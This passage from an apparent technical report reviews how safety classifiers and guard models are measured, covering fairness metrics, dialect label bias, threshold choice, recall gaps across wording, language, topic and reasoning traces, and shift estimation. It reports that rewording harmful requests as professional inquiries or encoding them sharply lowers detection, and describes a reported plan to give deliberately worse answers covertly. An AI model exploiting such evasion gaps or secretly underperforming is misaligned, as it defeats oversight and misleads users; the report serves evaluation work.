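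Two versions of Perspective API's toxicity classifier were tested on 77,000 simple sentences built from templates. The first version separated toxic from harmless sentences well when both contained the word "homosexual" (subgroup AUC 0.98), but it scored harmless sentences with the word above toxic sentences without it more than half the time (BPSN AUC 0.43). A later version, trained with extra non-toxic examples for such words, had a BPSN AUC of 0.91. Real comments revealed more bias than the templates did. Of the comments that mentioned homosexuality, 28% were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments, and a classifier trained on such data can easily learn to treat the word as a sign of toxicity.

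All these measures average over every possible threshold. Borkan and colleagues see that as an advantage, because results at a single threshold can change drastically when it moves. But most misuse classifiers run at one strict threshold, where recall may differ by 40 points between two input types even though their AUCs, at 0.995 and 0.950, look almost alike. A team should therefore also report recall at the threshold it uses.

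### Fairness measures that conflict

Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed two widely used definitions of fairness in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). Equalized odds requires both recall and the false-positive rate to be equal across groups. *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018) explains that equal opportunity is weaker because it requires equality only for the beneficial outcome. Hardt, Price and Srebro were considering decisions such as loans, where a positive prediction helps the person. A misuse flag helps potential victims and harms the user, so equal opportunity means equal recall from the perspective of potential victims, but equal false-positive rates from the perspective of harmless users.

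Some people also want equal precision, so that a flag means the same thing in every group. Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that an imperfect classifier generally can't have equal precision and equal error rates when prevalence differs. Rearranging the earlier formula for precision P gives

F = [π / (1 − π)] × [(1 − P) / P] × R

If recall R and precision P are the same in two groups but prevalence π is not, the false-positive rate F has to differ.

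In the invented service's English traffic, for example, new accounts have 800 misuse cases in 100,000 conversations, and established accounts have 800 in 700,000. The table shows what would have to change for new accounts to equalise each pair of measures if established accounts stayed at the current settings.

| Measures made equal | New accounts: recall / false-positive rate / precision | Established accounts: recall / false-positive rate / precision |
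|---|---|---|
| Recall and false-positive rate | 90% / 1% / 42% | 90% / 1% / 9% |
| Recall and precision | 90% / 7% / 9% | 90% / 1% / 9% |
| False-positive rate and precision | 13% / 1% / 9% | 90% / 1% / 9% |

In the second row, the service would wrongly flag seven times as large a share of harmless conversations from new accounts. In the third row, it would miss seven in eight misuse cases from new accounts. Neither change seems worth making to get equal precision.

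The conflict became well known through COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Chouldechova found that its precision was about equal for Black and white defendants at most cut-offs, but its error rates differed. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) suggests that equal precision tends to matter more to the decision-maker, and equal error rates to the people being judged. In misuse detection, precision determines how much of the reviewers' time is wasted, while a harmless user cares about the chance of being falsely flagged. In the first row, that chance is 1% per conversation for everyone, although a flag on an established account is far more likely to be wrong.

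### One threshold or several?

A team can try to equalise error rates by giving each group its own threshold. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026), which studies detectors of hidden marks in AI-written text, sets each language's threshold so that only a chosen share α of unmarked texts in that language score above it. It compares this with a single threshold set on all languages together.

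Separate thresholds work well when scores are shifted between input types, but badly when the classifier struggles to separate misuse from harmless use. In the bell-curve example with poor separation, raising recall in other languages from 50% to 90% would raise the false-positive rate there from 1% to about 15%, increasing the number of harmless conversations flagged from 2,000 to nearly 30,000. Equalising both recall and the false-positive rate across languages would require making detection in English worse. If the service lowered recall in English to the 50% of other languages, it would miss 640 more cases in English without catching any more in other languages.

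Length causes similar problems. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) studies detectors of AI-written text that average a score over a text's tokens, so scores for short texts vary more. If the threshold is set on 200-token texts and applied to 10-token texts, a simple calculation predicts a false-positive rate of 36% on the short texts. But human-written texts also score lower on average when they are short, and accounting for this reduces the prediction to about 2.5%. The threshold therefore produces few false positives on short texts, but recall is lower. The paper also shows that the length needed for reliable detection grows with the inverse square of the separation per token, so no choice of threshold can make a detector with weak separation reliable on short texts.

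Thresholds also need data from each group. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) tested systems that act on a decision only when their confidence passes a threshold, and set a limit on the share of those decisions that could be wrong. With a threshold chosen in English, the share of wrong decisions exceeded the limit in many languages. Thresholds fitted to each language on 83 labelled items kept it within the limit in 34 of 51 languages, but over 200 random splits of the data they failed 47% of the time on average. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which used 1,000 calibration items per language, also concludes that a guarantee obtained in English doesn't carry over to other languages and that each language needs its own sample.

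A misuse classifier's threshold is much easier to set for a fixed false-positive rate than for a fixed recall. When misuse is rare, the flag rate approximates the false-positive rate, so the team needs hardly any labels. With 10,000 conversations in a language, it can set a 1% false-positive rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. With 500, the margin is 0.9 points, and the team would do better to group similar languages. Setting thresholds for equal recall requires labelled misuse in each language, which is scarce.

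A single threshold is also reasonable if scores are accurate probabilities of misuse in every group, because it flags everyone at the same level of risk. Separate thresholds could then flag one user and pass another whose conversation is equally likely to be misuse. Separate thresholds make the most sense when scores are shifted between groups, the service can identify the group reliably, and it has enough traffic to set a threshold for each. Language often meets these conditions, but a user's dialect or religion usually doesn't, and trying to infer them would create new problems.

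### Labels that depend on dialect

The comparisons so far assume that labels are equally good in every group, but this assumption can be badly wrong. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that widely used hate-speech datasets linked features of African American English with toxicity. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect as offensive. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told its likely dialect, so part of the problem lay in the labelling. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found a similar bias in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets, also in 2019.

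Biased labels can make a biased classifier look fair. Suppose 200 of 10,000 posts in a dialect are really offensive. A classifier flags 180 of these and 490 of the harmless posts, so its recall is 90% and its false-positive rate is 5%. If the annotators are biased in the same way and mark 300 of those 490 harmless posts as offensive, measured recall rises to 96% and the measured false-positive rate falls to 2%. If the true false-positive rate in standard English is also 2%, the gap between the dialect and standard English disappears from the results.

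Replacing the annotators with language models may not help. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 18 of the 19 models tested rated texts in African American English as more toxic than texts in standard American English. All 19 rated the writers as less educated. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) tests for the same bias in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. It also notes that people who don't speak African American English often perceive it as obscene.

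Two groups of annotators can give the same average score while objecting to different comments. In a large hate-speech dataset examined in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026), white annotators gave a mean score of 0.07 and non-white annotators 0.03, on a scale where scores typically varied by more than two points. These similar averages are some evidence that neither group is stricter overall, but the scale already corrects for how severe each annotator is. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) models how groups defined by gender, race and sexuality rate identical comments, and how the make-up of a moderation team affects what it removes. A team that measures a dialect gap should therefore report who labelled the cases, and how much the gap changes when speakers of the dialect relabel a random subset.

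### Testing hundreds of cells

A team that compares enough groups will find apparent gaps even if no real ones exist. Twenty languages, ten topics and four lengths make 800 cells. If the classifier performed identically in all of them and the team tested each at the 5% level, about 40 would appear to differ from the average by chance, half of them for the worse. A team that reported only the worst cells could fill a report with these chance results.

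The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so a cell counts as deviant only if its p-value (the probability of a deviation at least this large by chance) is below 0.00006. This keeps the risk of even one false finding under 5%, but it misses many real deviations. With 50 planted cases per cell and an average recall of 82%, a cell's recall would have to fall to about 60% to count as deviant.

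Controlling the false discovery rate (the expected share of findings that are false) is usually more practical. In the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the team ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank k at which the p-value is no more than k × 10% / 800, and reports the first k cells. If k is 30, the cut-off is 0.00375. About three of 800 cells would fall below that by chance alone, so roughly 27 of the 30 findings should be real.

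The team can also run fewer tests. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) proposes a hierarchy of tests for classifiers whose performance has dropped. The first checks whether any reasonably large subgroup has suffered an unacceptable loss, and only if one has do later tests look for the attributes responsible. Partial pooling also makes extreme results in small cells less likely to mislead. The tests still need some detail, because broad averages can hide the pattern. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, which concerns models' own responses, predicting from language alone gave an AUC of 0.53, compared with 0.90 when predicting from the combination of prompt and language.

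The most convincing check is to retest the suspicious cells on new cases. If all 40 deviations were due to chance, only about one cell would deviate significantly in the same direction again. With 50 new cases per cell, the retest takes 2,000 planted cases, compared with 40,000 for the first round.

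## How large are the measured differences between input types?

Recent tests have found recall gaps of 30 to more than 60 percentage points between input types for a single classifier. Most of these tests cover guard models, which are language models trained as misuse classifiers. Several teams tested Meta's Llama Guard 3, so its results allow a rough comparison between input attributes. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varied how openly a request broke a rule, *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varied the topic, and *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (Khan, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) varied the language.

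| What varied | Easier type: recall | Harder type: recall | False-positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Plain requests: 34% | Requests worded as professional inquiries: 3% | 3% and 1% |
| Topic | Cybersecurity: 70% | Code generation: 7.5% | About 1% for both |
| Language | English: 43% | Igbo: 9% | Not measured |

Each row comes from a different test set, so the table can't show which attribute matters most. A fourth study, by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *TRACE*, compared prompts, reasoning and final answers but reports most results only as F1 scores.

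### What an F1 score hides

F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

On a test set that is half misuse, with recall R and false-positive rate F, this becomes

F1 = 2R / (1 + R + F)

Classifiers that perform very differently can have similar F1 scores. On Zhao and colleagues' plain requests, the version of Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion parameters flagged 34% of the misuse and 3% of the harmless requests, for an F1 of 0.50. The version with 1 billion parameters had an F1 of 0.48, but it flagged 46% of both the misuse and the harmless requests, so its flags did not help distinguish between them. On the invented service, the larger version would wrongly flag about 30,000 harmless conversations and the smaller one about 459,000.

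A classifier that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67 on a test set where half the inputs are misuse. Nine of the 11 existing classifiers that Zhao and colleagues tested scored lower than that on plain requests.

F1 also depends on the share of misuse in the test set. With 82% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, the invented service's classifier would have an F1 of 0.90 on a test set that is half misuse, but only 0.24 on the service's own traffic. F1 scores from two test sets are therefore hard to compare unless both contain the same share of misuse.

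### Wording

Zhao and colleagues used a language model to turn 17 AI laws, draft laws and guidelines into risk categories and rules. For each rule, they generated requests that plainly broke it, then had these reworded to look like legitimate professional or bureaucratic inquiries with the same harmful intent. Each type of request also had harmless counterparts on the same subject.

Across the 11 existing classifiers, average recall fell from 45% on plain requests to 19% on reworded ones, and the average false-positive rate fell from 15% to 6%. These drops may come from a shift in scores, poorer separation of misuse from harmless requests, or both.

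The published rates give a rough way to tell which. If scores follow bell curves of equal spread, as in the earlier example, recall and the false-positive rate together determine the AUC.

| Classifier | Plain: recall / false-positive rate | Reworded: recall / false-positive rate | Implied AUC: plain, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 67% / 22% | 21% / 2% | 0.80, 0.81 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 34% / 3% | 3% / 1% | 0.85, 0.62 |
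| gpt-oss-safeguard | 94% / 27% | 72% / 0% | 0.94, above 0.98 |

PolyGuard-Qwen, a classifier unrelated to Kang and colleagues' similarly named test set, separates harmful requests from harmless ones about as well when they are reworded as when they are plain. Its 46-point loss of recall therefore looks like a shift in scores. Llama Guard 3 seems to lose most of its ability to separate them when they are reworded. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard may separate the reworded requests better than the plain ones, although its recall on them is 22 points lower. The AUCs are approximate because the published rates are rounded to whole percentages, but the difference between PolyGuard-Qwen and Llama Guard 3 is too large to come from rounding.

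Karne's test of blunt, direct and indirect requests, described earlier, used thresholds closer to those a developer would choose, and all four of its classifiers showed the same pattern.

### Language

Khan and colleagues gave the classifiers the same requests in every language. They collected 440 requests to write articles about false claims that had spread in eight regions in 2025, and translated each one by hand into eight languages. They then swapped in places, people and organisations from 195 countries to produce 83,660 prompts per language. The table shows the share of prompts that three classifiers flagged.

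| Language | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.1% | 42.6% | 6% |
| Arabic | 5.0% | 46.7% | 4% |
| French | 8.3% | 37.8% | 4% |
| Turkish | 7.6% | 33.8% | 5% |
| Urdu | 10.2% | 50.3% | 3% |
| Farsi | 4.7% | 31.9% | 5% |
| Nepali | 4.0% | 42.2% | 2% |
| Igbo | 2.4% | 9.1% | 0% |

These shares are recall only if the prompts broke the classifier's policy, which is doubtful for all three. The Llama Guard models work from a fixed list of harms. One prompt asks for an article about how full-time jobs were falling throughout the Biden administration. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't clearly fit any category on Llama Guard 3's list, so passing it may be correct under the classifier's own rules. They attribute most of the jump in the flagged share between Llama Guard 2 and 3 to a new defamation category. In English the jump was 36 percentage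 points, which is more than the gap between English and any other language in the table.

ShieldGemma, a classifier from Google, takes a written policy as input along with each prompt. The researchers gave it a rule against claims that are "demonstrably false", which nominally covered the prompts. But applying that rule requires information about which claims are false, and Google released ShieldGemma in 2024, before these claims spread. Google also designed it to detect sexual content, dangerous content, hate and harassment, so its drop from 6% in English to 0% in Igbo is little evidence of how well it detects those harms in Igbo. And because it flagged only 6% in English, its detection rate couldn't fall by more than six points in another language, even if it didn't work there at all.

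Llama Guard 3's result in Igbo is better evidence of a language gap, because the claims and the policy were the same in all eight languages. Chance is unlikely to explain the 34-point gap between English and Igbo. The 83,660 prompts are variations on 440 requests, so the margin of error is wider than it would be for independent prompts, but even if every variation of a request got the same verdict, it would be about 5 points. Poor translation is also an unlikely cause, because outside native speakers judged 98.6% of a sample of the translated Igbo names to be correct, and the researchers translated the requests by hand.

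The study does not give a false-positive rate for the classifiers. Llama Guard 3 flagged more prompts in Urdu than in English, which could mean that it detects more misinformation in Urdu or that it is more likely to flag Urdu text in general. Khan and colleagues also wrote 400 requests for articles about true claims and translated them into the same languages, but they used these only to test a fact-checking system. Running the classifiers on these requests would have helped to distinguish between the two explanations.

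Zhao and colleagues report results by language only for BabelGuard-7B, a classifier they built themselves, and only as F1. Across languages, the scores ranged from 0.95 to 0.99 on plain requests, 0.88 to 0.93 on reworded requests and 0.62 to 0.68 on model responses. BabelGuard flagged almost no harmless responses overall, so the range for responses corresponds to a recall of roughly 45% to 52%. The gaps between languages are small, but the researchers had trained the classifier on all 13 language settings, most of them widely used languages such as Spanish and Japanese. They also wrote the requests separately in each language, based on different laws, so the scores don't compare the same requests across languages.

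Wu and colleagues found higher F1 scores in Chinese than in English for 17 of 18 classifiers on prompts and for all 18 on reasoning. The Chinese half of the test set may contain a larger share of unsafe text, which would explain part of the difference. ShieldGemma-9B and Llama Guard 2 had the two largest gains on both reasoning and final answers. Both flag far too much harmless text, and the F1 of such a classifier rises when a larger share of the text is unsafe.

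Alibaba reports that early tests of its own classifier, *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), showed weaker results in several language families, including Slavic, Uralic and Austronesian, so it translated training data into 25 languages. Most of these studies find some language gap, but the languages that do worse and the size of the gap vary between studies.

### Topic and policy

Kang and colleagues collected more than 150 policies from eight domains, including law, finance, social media and cybersecurity. Language models then wrote a balanced set of violations and harmless counterparts. Average recall was 61% in cybersecurity and 29% in code generation, and all 19 classifiers had higher recall in cybersecurity.

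The main results give F1 and recall, but the false-positive rate follows from these if half the cases are harmless:

F = 2R / F1 − 1 − R

The false-positive rates below come from this formula. They are approximate, since some published scores may average several sources.

| Classifier | Law: recall / false-positive rate | Code: recall / false-positive rate | Cybersecurity: recall / false-positive rate |
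|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 87% / 92% | 36% / 5% | 86% / 10% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 49% / 73% | 7.5% / 1% | 70% / 1% |
| WildGuard | 64% / 3% | 50% / 33% | 86% / 29% |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 74% / 11% | 55% / 17% | 90% / 22% |

Llama Guard 2 has the highest recall of all 19 classifiers in law, but apparently only because it flags nearly everything there, so choosing a classifier by recall alone would be a mistake. Llama Guard 3's gap between code and cybersecurity comes almost entirely from a difference in how often it misses misuse.

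Differences in policy probably explain much of the gap. The code domain includes insecure programming patterns and biased implementations, which many safety classifiers were never meant to catch. Scores also vary within a domain. On rules drawn from Instagram's policies, the average F1 was 0.72 for hate speech and 0.27 for identity misrepresentation. Llama Guard's F1 for misinformation rose from 0.05 in the first version to 0.69 in the fourth. Its F1 for hate speech peaked at 0.78 in the third version and fell to 0.73 in the fourth.

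Zhao and colleagues measured how much it helps to include the relevant rule in a classifier's input. They trained a version of BabelGuard-7B on nine-tenths of the rules, then tested it on cases involving the remaining tenth, with and without the relevant rule in the input.

| Input | Without the rule: recall / false-positive rate | With the rule: recall / false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 65% / 16% | 77% / 9% |
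| Reworded requests | 56% / 6% | 72% / 4% |
| Responses | 27% / 1% | 42% / 0% |

Recall rose while false positives fell, and changing the threshold can't do both. The comparison with other classifiers in that study is also uneven, because only gpt-oss-safeguard and BabelGuard-7B received the relevant rule with each input. OpenAI's moderation service didn't receive the rule and caught 1% of the plain requests. The low rate may be mostly because requests fell outside its policy, since some of the rules concern how companies develop and deploy AI.

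Kang and colleagues conclude that classifiers have a "conservative bias" because precision tends to be higher than recall. In social media, for example, average precision was 70% and average recall 48%, which on a balanced test set implies that the classifiers flagged about 20% of the harmless cases. Few operators would call a classifier with those rates conservative at the invented service's prevalence of 0.2%, where its precision would be about 0.5%.

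### Prompts, reasoning and final answers

A model that reasons before it answers can write something harmful in its reasoning and then refuse in its final answer. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a user asks how to hide mace from airport security. The model describes ways to do it in its reasoning, then refuses in its answer.

In one study, 18 classifiers had an average F1 of 76% on prompts, 71% on final answers and 66% on reasoning. Fourteen of them scored highest on prompts and lowest on reasoning. The test data were 5,000 usable sets of prompt, reasoning and answer, which came from giving 1,993 prompts to four small reasoning models, two of them altered to remove their refusals.

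These averages probably exaggerate the difference, because F1 tends to be lower when a smaller share of cases is unsafe. Published results for one classifier imply that about 53% of the prompts in the scored set were unsafe, compared with 46% of the reasoning and 45% of the answers. Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard-8B had an F1 of 88.3% on prompts and 84.3% on reasoning. If 53% of the reasoning had been unsafe, the same error rates would have given an F1 of about 86.3%, so roughly half of the four-point gap may come from the lower share of unsafe cases.

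The prompts may also be easier to classify because the safe and unsafe ones come from different sources. The unsafe prompts come from S-Eval, a safety benchmark that applies various attack strategies to its requests, and the safe ones come from ordinary chatbot conversations in WildChat. A classifier could score well by recognising the style of each source rather than detecting harm.

YuFeng-XGuard-8B had a recall of 86% and a false-positive rate of 16% on reasoning, compared with 89% and 15% on final answers. Other classifiers show a much larger drop. For example, WildGuard's F1 was 86% on prompts, 70% on answers and 60% on reasoning. Developers trained most of these classifiers on prompts and answers, so some of the drop is probably due to a lack of training on reasoning.

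Zhao and colleagues also found responses harder to classify than requests. gpt-oss-safeguard's recall was 72% on reworded requests and 44% on responses, with a false-positive rate of 0% on both. BabelGuard-7B's recall fell from 97% to 49%, and its false-positive rate fell from 19% to 0%. The researchers deliberately produced responses close to the line between allowed and forbidden and left all of them out of the training data, so BabelGuard-7B's 48-point drop is a poor estimate of the drop on a real service.

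### Length, turns and media

Kang and colleagues compared single messages with conversations in which the user's intent emerges gradually. They left out five classifiers that performed very poorly. Twelve of the remaining 14 had a higher F1 on conversations than on single messages in the code domain, and 13 did in cybersecurity, with an average gain of more than five points. Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra context makes harmful intent easier to recognise.

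That explanation is plausible, but a conversation differs from a single message in length, wording and number of turns. The gain could also reflect either fewer missed cases or fewer false positives. If a classifier starts with 50% recall and a 20% false-positive rate, a five-point gain in F1 could come from recall rising to 56% or from the false-positive rate falling to 7%. The drop in false positives would matter far more on live traffic.

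None of the four test sets varies only the length of the input. For instance, reasoning may differ from a prompt in length as well as in kind, since Wu and colleagues let their models write up to 6,000 tokens. A controlled test would add harmless text before the same harmful request in some versions and after it in others, and do the same with harmless requests to measure false alarms.

Wu and colleagues report separate results for one format, requests in a cipher or another encoding. Classifiers did badly on these, and F1 is especially misleading here. The highest F1 on the reasoning that accompanied these requests was 55%, shared by two versions of ShieldGemma. Their scores were identical to two decimal places on prompts, reasoning and answers, as one would expect if both flagged everything.

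All four test sets contain only text, so they give no figures for images, audio or the logs of AI agents. OpenAI's image-generator test, discussed earlier, reported recall for images, but its prompts and pictures have no text-only counterpart. A gap between media is hard to measure fairly because few requests keep the same meaning when converted to a picture or a recording. Spoken requests are probably the easiest to start with, since a team can record people reading existing text prompts aloud.

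### False alarms on harmless inputs

Some harmless inputs are much more likely to trigger a classifier than others. Zhao and colleagues made harmless requests by changing harmful ones as little as possible. For example, their instructions to annotators contrast asking how to break into a house without getting caught with asking about the legal consequences of doing so. On the plain version of these requests, false-positive rates ranged from 0% for OpenAI's moderation service, which also caught almost no misuse, to 46% for the smallest Llama Guard 3. The rate for gpt-oss-safeguard was 27%.

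Rates like these are useful for comparing classifiers but would be far too high as estimates for ordinary traffic. If 5,000 of the invented service's 998,000 harmless conversations resembled these requests, a classifier that flagged 27% of them would produce 1,350 false alarms, adding less than 0.14 percentage points to its overall false-positive rate. The 27% is more relevant for people who often ask such questions, like crime writers or security staff.

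Topics can also cause false alarms. Wu and colleagues describe gpt-oss-safeguard classifying general overviews of investment products as unqualified financial advice. Khan and colleagues' fact-checking system searched the web before letting a model write an article. It reduced misinformation by up to 53%, but also blocked many articles about true claims when it couldn't find clear confirmation.

Tests of Perspective API with the word "homosexual" already showed in 2019 that harmless words can set off a classifier. Retraining on non-toxic examples fixes the problem for words on a developer's list, but other harmless words may still set off the classifier.

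Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with strict filters because the underlying model is very good at hacking. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" made the service switch to a less capable model. The same question got a normal answer later that week. Anthropic said it was working to reduce false positives.

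This shows that the filter made an absurd mistake, but one question can't show how often it did so. On a service with 100 million harmless conversations, even a false-positive rate of 0.05% would mean 50,000 were wrongly flagged. The later answer also doesn't show whether fixing the mistake made the filter miss more misuse.

Most of the outcry about Fable 5 was about Anthropic's plan to give deliberately worse answers, without telling the user, to people who seemed to be asking for help with developing frontier language models. After objections, Anthropic switched to downgrading them openly. The change also matters for measurement, because users can report a false alarm only if they know it happened. They can't notice most misses, so public complaints will tend to make a classifier look too strict even when it also misses a lot of misuse.

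### Problems with the test sets

Language models wrote most of the cases in these studies, and other language models supplied most of the reference labels. Zhao and colleagues had five models label each case and kept only those on which at least four agreed. This removes many labeling mistakes, but also the unclear cases, where classifiers probably do worst. Human annotators agreed with the final labels 81.6% of the time on average. Some of the disagreement must come from mistakes by the annotators, who were not experts. Still, labels this uncertain could easily account for small differences, such as the six-point range between languages.

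Labels from a model may also favour classifiers built on related models. Wu and colleagues found that classifiers built on Alibaba's Qwen models generally did best. But one of the three models that supplied the labels was a Qwen model, and so were two of the four that wrote the text. Related models may make the same mistakes, and a classifier that repeats a mistake in the labels is scored as correct.

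Training data gives some classifiers an advantage. *YuFeng-XGuard* describes S-Eval as a key foundation of its training set, and S-Eval also supplied the unsafe prompts in Wu and colleagues' test. The company also used its models to relabel data from various public sources, and dropped about 10% of the data because the verdict changed from safe to unsafe or the reverse.

In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) show how much familiarity can matter by comparing F1 scores for the same design trained on different datasets.

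| Training data | F1 on WildGuardMix | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 89% | 69% |
| ToxicChat | 74% | 84% |

F1 is lower on ToxicChat in the first row but higher in the second, so harder inputs in one dataset can't explain both gaps, and at least part of each comes from the training data. The two datasets may also differ in policy and in their share of misuse, and either difference could change F1 even if the classifier detected misuse equally well in both.

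### Which differences recur

The effect of wording has the best support because it appears in both Karne's test and Zhao and colleagues' test, which used different harmful requests and different methods of setting thresholds. The effect ranges from about 20 points to nearly 80, so a developer can expect lower recall on indirect requests but can't use these results to predict how much lower.

Two studies also find that final answers are harder for classifiers to judge than prompts. Features of both studies probably enlarge this gap, including differences in the share of unsafe text and deliberately difficult responses. Only Wu and colleagues compare reasoning with final answers, and the difference is small for the one classifier for which full error rates are available.

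Only one study measured the gap between code and cybersecurity, although it found the gap in all 19 classifiers. Three sources support the more general finding that classifiers miss topics outside their policy. Recall varies widely between domains, newer versions of Llama Guard catch more misinformation, and BabelGuard improves when given the missing rule.

Differences between languages don't run in a consistent direction. All but the oldest of the classifiers Khan and colleagues tested did worst on Igbo, but that is one study of one kind of harm. The advantage of Chinese over English also rests on one study and may come from the mix of cases. Developers can't take the recall gap for a language from these papers and would have to measure it on their own classifier and policy.

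The finding with the weakest evidence is that classifiers do better on conversations than on single messages. It comes from one synthetic dataset covering two domains, and the comparison uses only F1.

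## Does an estimate hold when traffic or users change?

A recall estimate describes the traffic that the team sampled, and traffic changes. Three kinds of change affect the estimate in different ways.

- The mix of inputs can shift, for example when more misuse arrives in languages other than English. The classifier catches the same share of each kind of misuse as before, but overall recall changes because some kinds are now more common.
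- Prevalence can shift. If misuse of every kind doubled on the invented service, recall would still be 82%, but misses would double to 720 and precision would rise from 14% to 25%.
- The link between input and harm can shift, because people find new kinds of misuse or the developer rewrites its policy. A new model or threshold has a similar effect. The selection function itself then changes, so old measurements no longer apply.

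A policy change can substantially change recall even when the classifier and traffic stay the same. In the earlier example with three experts, recall would drop by 17 points if the service began to count a case as misuse on one vote instead of two.

In real data, the three kinds of change are hard to tell apart. *Hatevolution* (2025) found that most language models got worse at detecting hateful posts between 2017 and 2022, and better at recognising harmless ones. New slang could explain this, but so could a drop in the share of hateful posts in the data, because the results are F1 scores, which depend on prevalence.

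### Reweighting to a new mix

Suppose that other languages grow from 20% to 50% of the invented service's misuse, while the total stays at 2,000 cases. Recall is still 90% in English and 50% in other languages, so the team can weight its old measurements by the new shares, as it did with blatant and subtle cases:

new recall = 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%

A team that had measured only the overall recall of 82% couldn't calculate recall under the new mix. Under the old mix, 82% could come from recall of 90% in English and 50% in other languages, but also from 80% and 90%, or 100% and 10%. Under the new mix, those pairs give overall recall of 70%, 85% and 55%, respectively.

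The team can estimate the new shares of misuse by weighting confirmed catches by 1/S, as before. It can't use shares of traffic instead, because misuse can grow in a language while ordinary traffic stays the same. The classifier would now catch 900 cases in English and 500 in other languages, and weighting would give an estimate of 1,000 cases for each group. Without the weights, the team would see catches fall from 1,640 to 1,400 and might conclude that misuse had fallen by 15%.

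Reweighting by language works only while recall within each language group stays the same. In the planted-case example, recall in other languages is 50% because 40% of the misuse there is blatant. If that share fell to 20%, recall in other languages would be 34%, and overall recall under the new mix would be 62%.

The new estimate may also be less precise, because it can depend more on a poorly measured group. Suppose the margin of error on recall is 3 points in English and 10 points in other languages. If other languages grow from 20% to 50% of misuse, the margin on overall recall grows from 3.1 to 5.2 points.

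### Old labels and new scores

Developers often have classifier scores for all of this month's traffic but labels only from an earlier month. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) sets out the assumptions needed to estimate prevalence from such data.

In the calibration phase, the team scores everything in a base dataset and has people label a sample of it. The team then uses the labels to fit a calibration curve, which gives the probability that a case with a given score is a true case. Combining the curve with the distribution of scores gives the number of true and false cases at every score, from which the team can calculate prevalence and recall.

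In the extrapolation phase, the team scores a new dataset but collects no new labels, so it has to assume that something has stayed the same. Wu and Resnick consider two possibilities:

- With a stable calibration curve, a case with a given score is as likely to be misuse as before. The team adds up these probabilities over the new scores.
- With stable class-conditional densities, misuse cases have the same spread of scores as before, and so do harmless cases. The team looks for the prevalence at which a mixture of the two best matches the new scores.

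The two assumptions can lead to very different estimates. Suppose flags on the invented service rise from 11,620 to 13,240 in a month, and the team uses only two score ranges, flagged and unflagged. If the calibration curve is stable, 14% of flagged and 0.036% of unflagged conversations are still misuse, for a total of about 2,230 cases, 11% more than before. If the densities are stable, recall remains 82% and the false-positive rate remains 1%, so the Rogan-Gladen formula gives 4,000 cases, twice as many as before.

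A team can't tell from the flag counts which answer is right, but it probably could by reading 300 of the new flags. About 14% of them should be misuse if the curve is stable, and about 25% if the densities are stable. Assuming stable densities also means assuming that recall hasn't changed, so a team that relies on this assumption can't detect a change in recall.

Wu and Resnick suggest asking whether the true class shapes the input or the input determines the label. In the first case, as when a disease produces symptoms, stable score densities within each class are more plausible. In the second, as when readers find a comment toxic because of its words, a stable calibration curve is more plausible. Even then, the curve can change if two kinds of input get the same score and one becomes more common. Misuse fits both descriptions, because a user's harmful aim shapes the request but experts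 label it by reading the text.

They also simulated datasets in which they knew what had stayed the same.

| What stayed the same | Classifier | True prevalence: old, new | New estimate, assuming stable curve | New estimate, assuming stable densities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Densities | Strong | 20.0%, 60.0% | 52.6% | 60.2% |
| Densities | Weak | 20.0%, 60.0% | 23.9% | 60.5% |
| Curve | Strong | 23.1%, 59.7% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
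| Curve | Weak | 31.2%, 33.4% | 33.3% | 98.0% |

Even a weak classifier gives a good estimate under the right assumption, and a strong classifier limits the error caused by the wrong one. In the last row, prevalence barely changed, but the estimate under the wrong assumption is 98%.

Wu and Resnick estimated how many comments on news stories were toxic in each week of 2022. They used Perspective API scores and crowdworkers' labels for about 1,150 comments each from Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube, all posted in August 2021. The overall estimates were 12.9% for YouTube, 9.4% for Twitter/X and 7.8% for Reddit. Towards the end of the year, the estimate for Twitter/X was higher than Reddit's assuming a stable curve, but lower assuming stable densities. The choice of assumption affected the estimates far more than sampling error did.

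In May 2022, Perspective API began giving many comments much lower scores. The toxicity estimates that assumed stable densities immediately fell sharply, while those that assumed a stable curve changed little. Toxicity is unlikely to have dropped suddenly and permanently just when the software changed, so Wu and Resnick count this in favour of the stable curve. They suggest labelling a second sample from later data to see what has stayed the same.

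### Alarms that need no labels

A team can also monitor the scores and, when they change, collect new labels. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested an automatic alarm on Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and two much smaller classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation.

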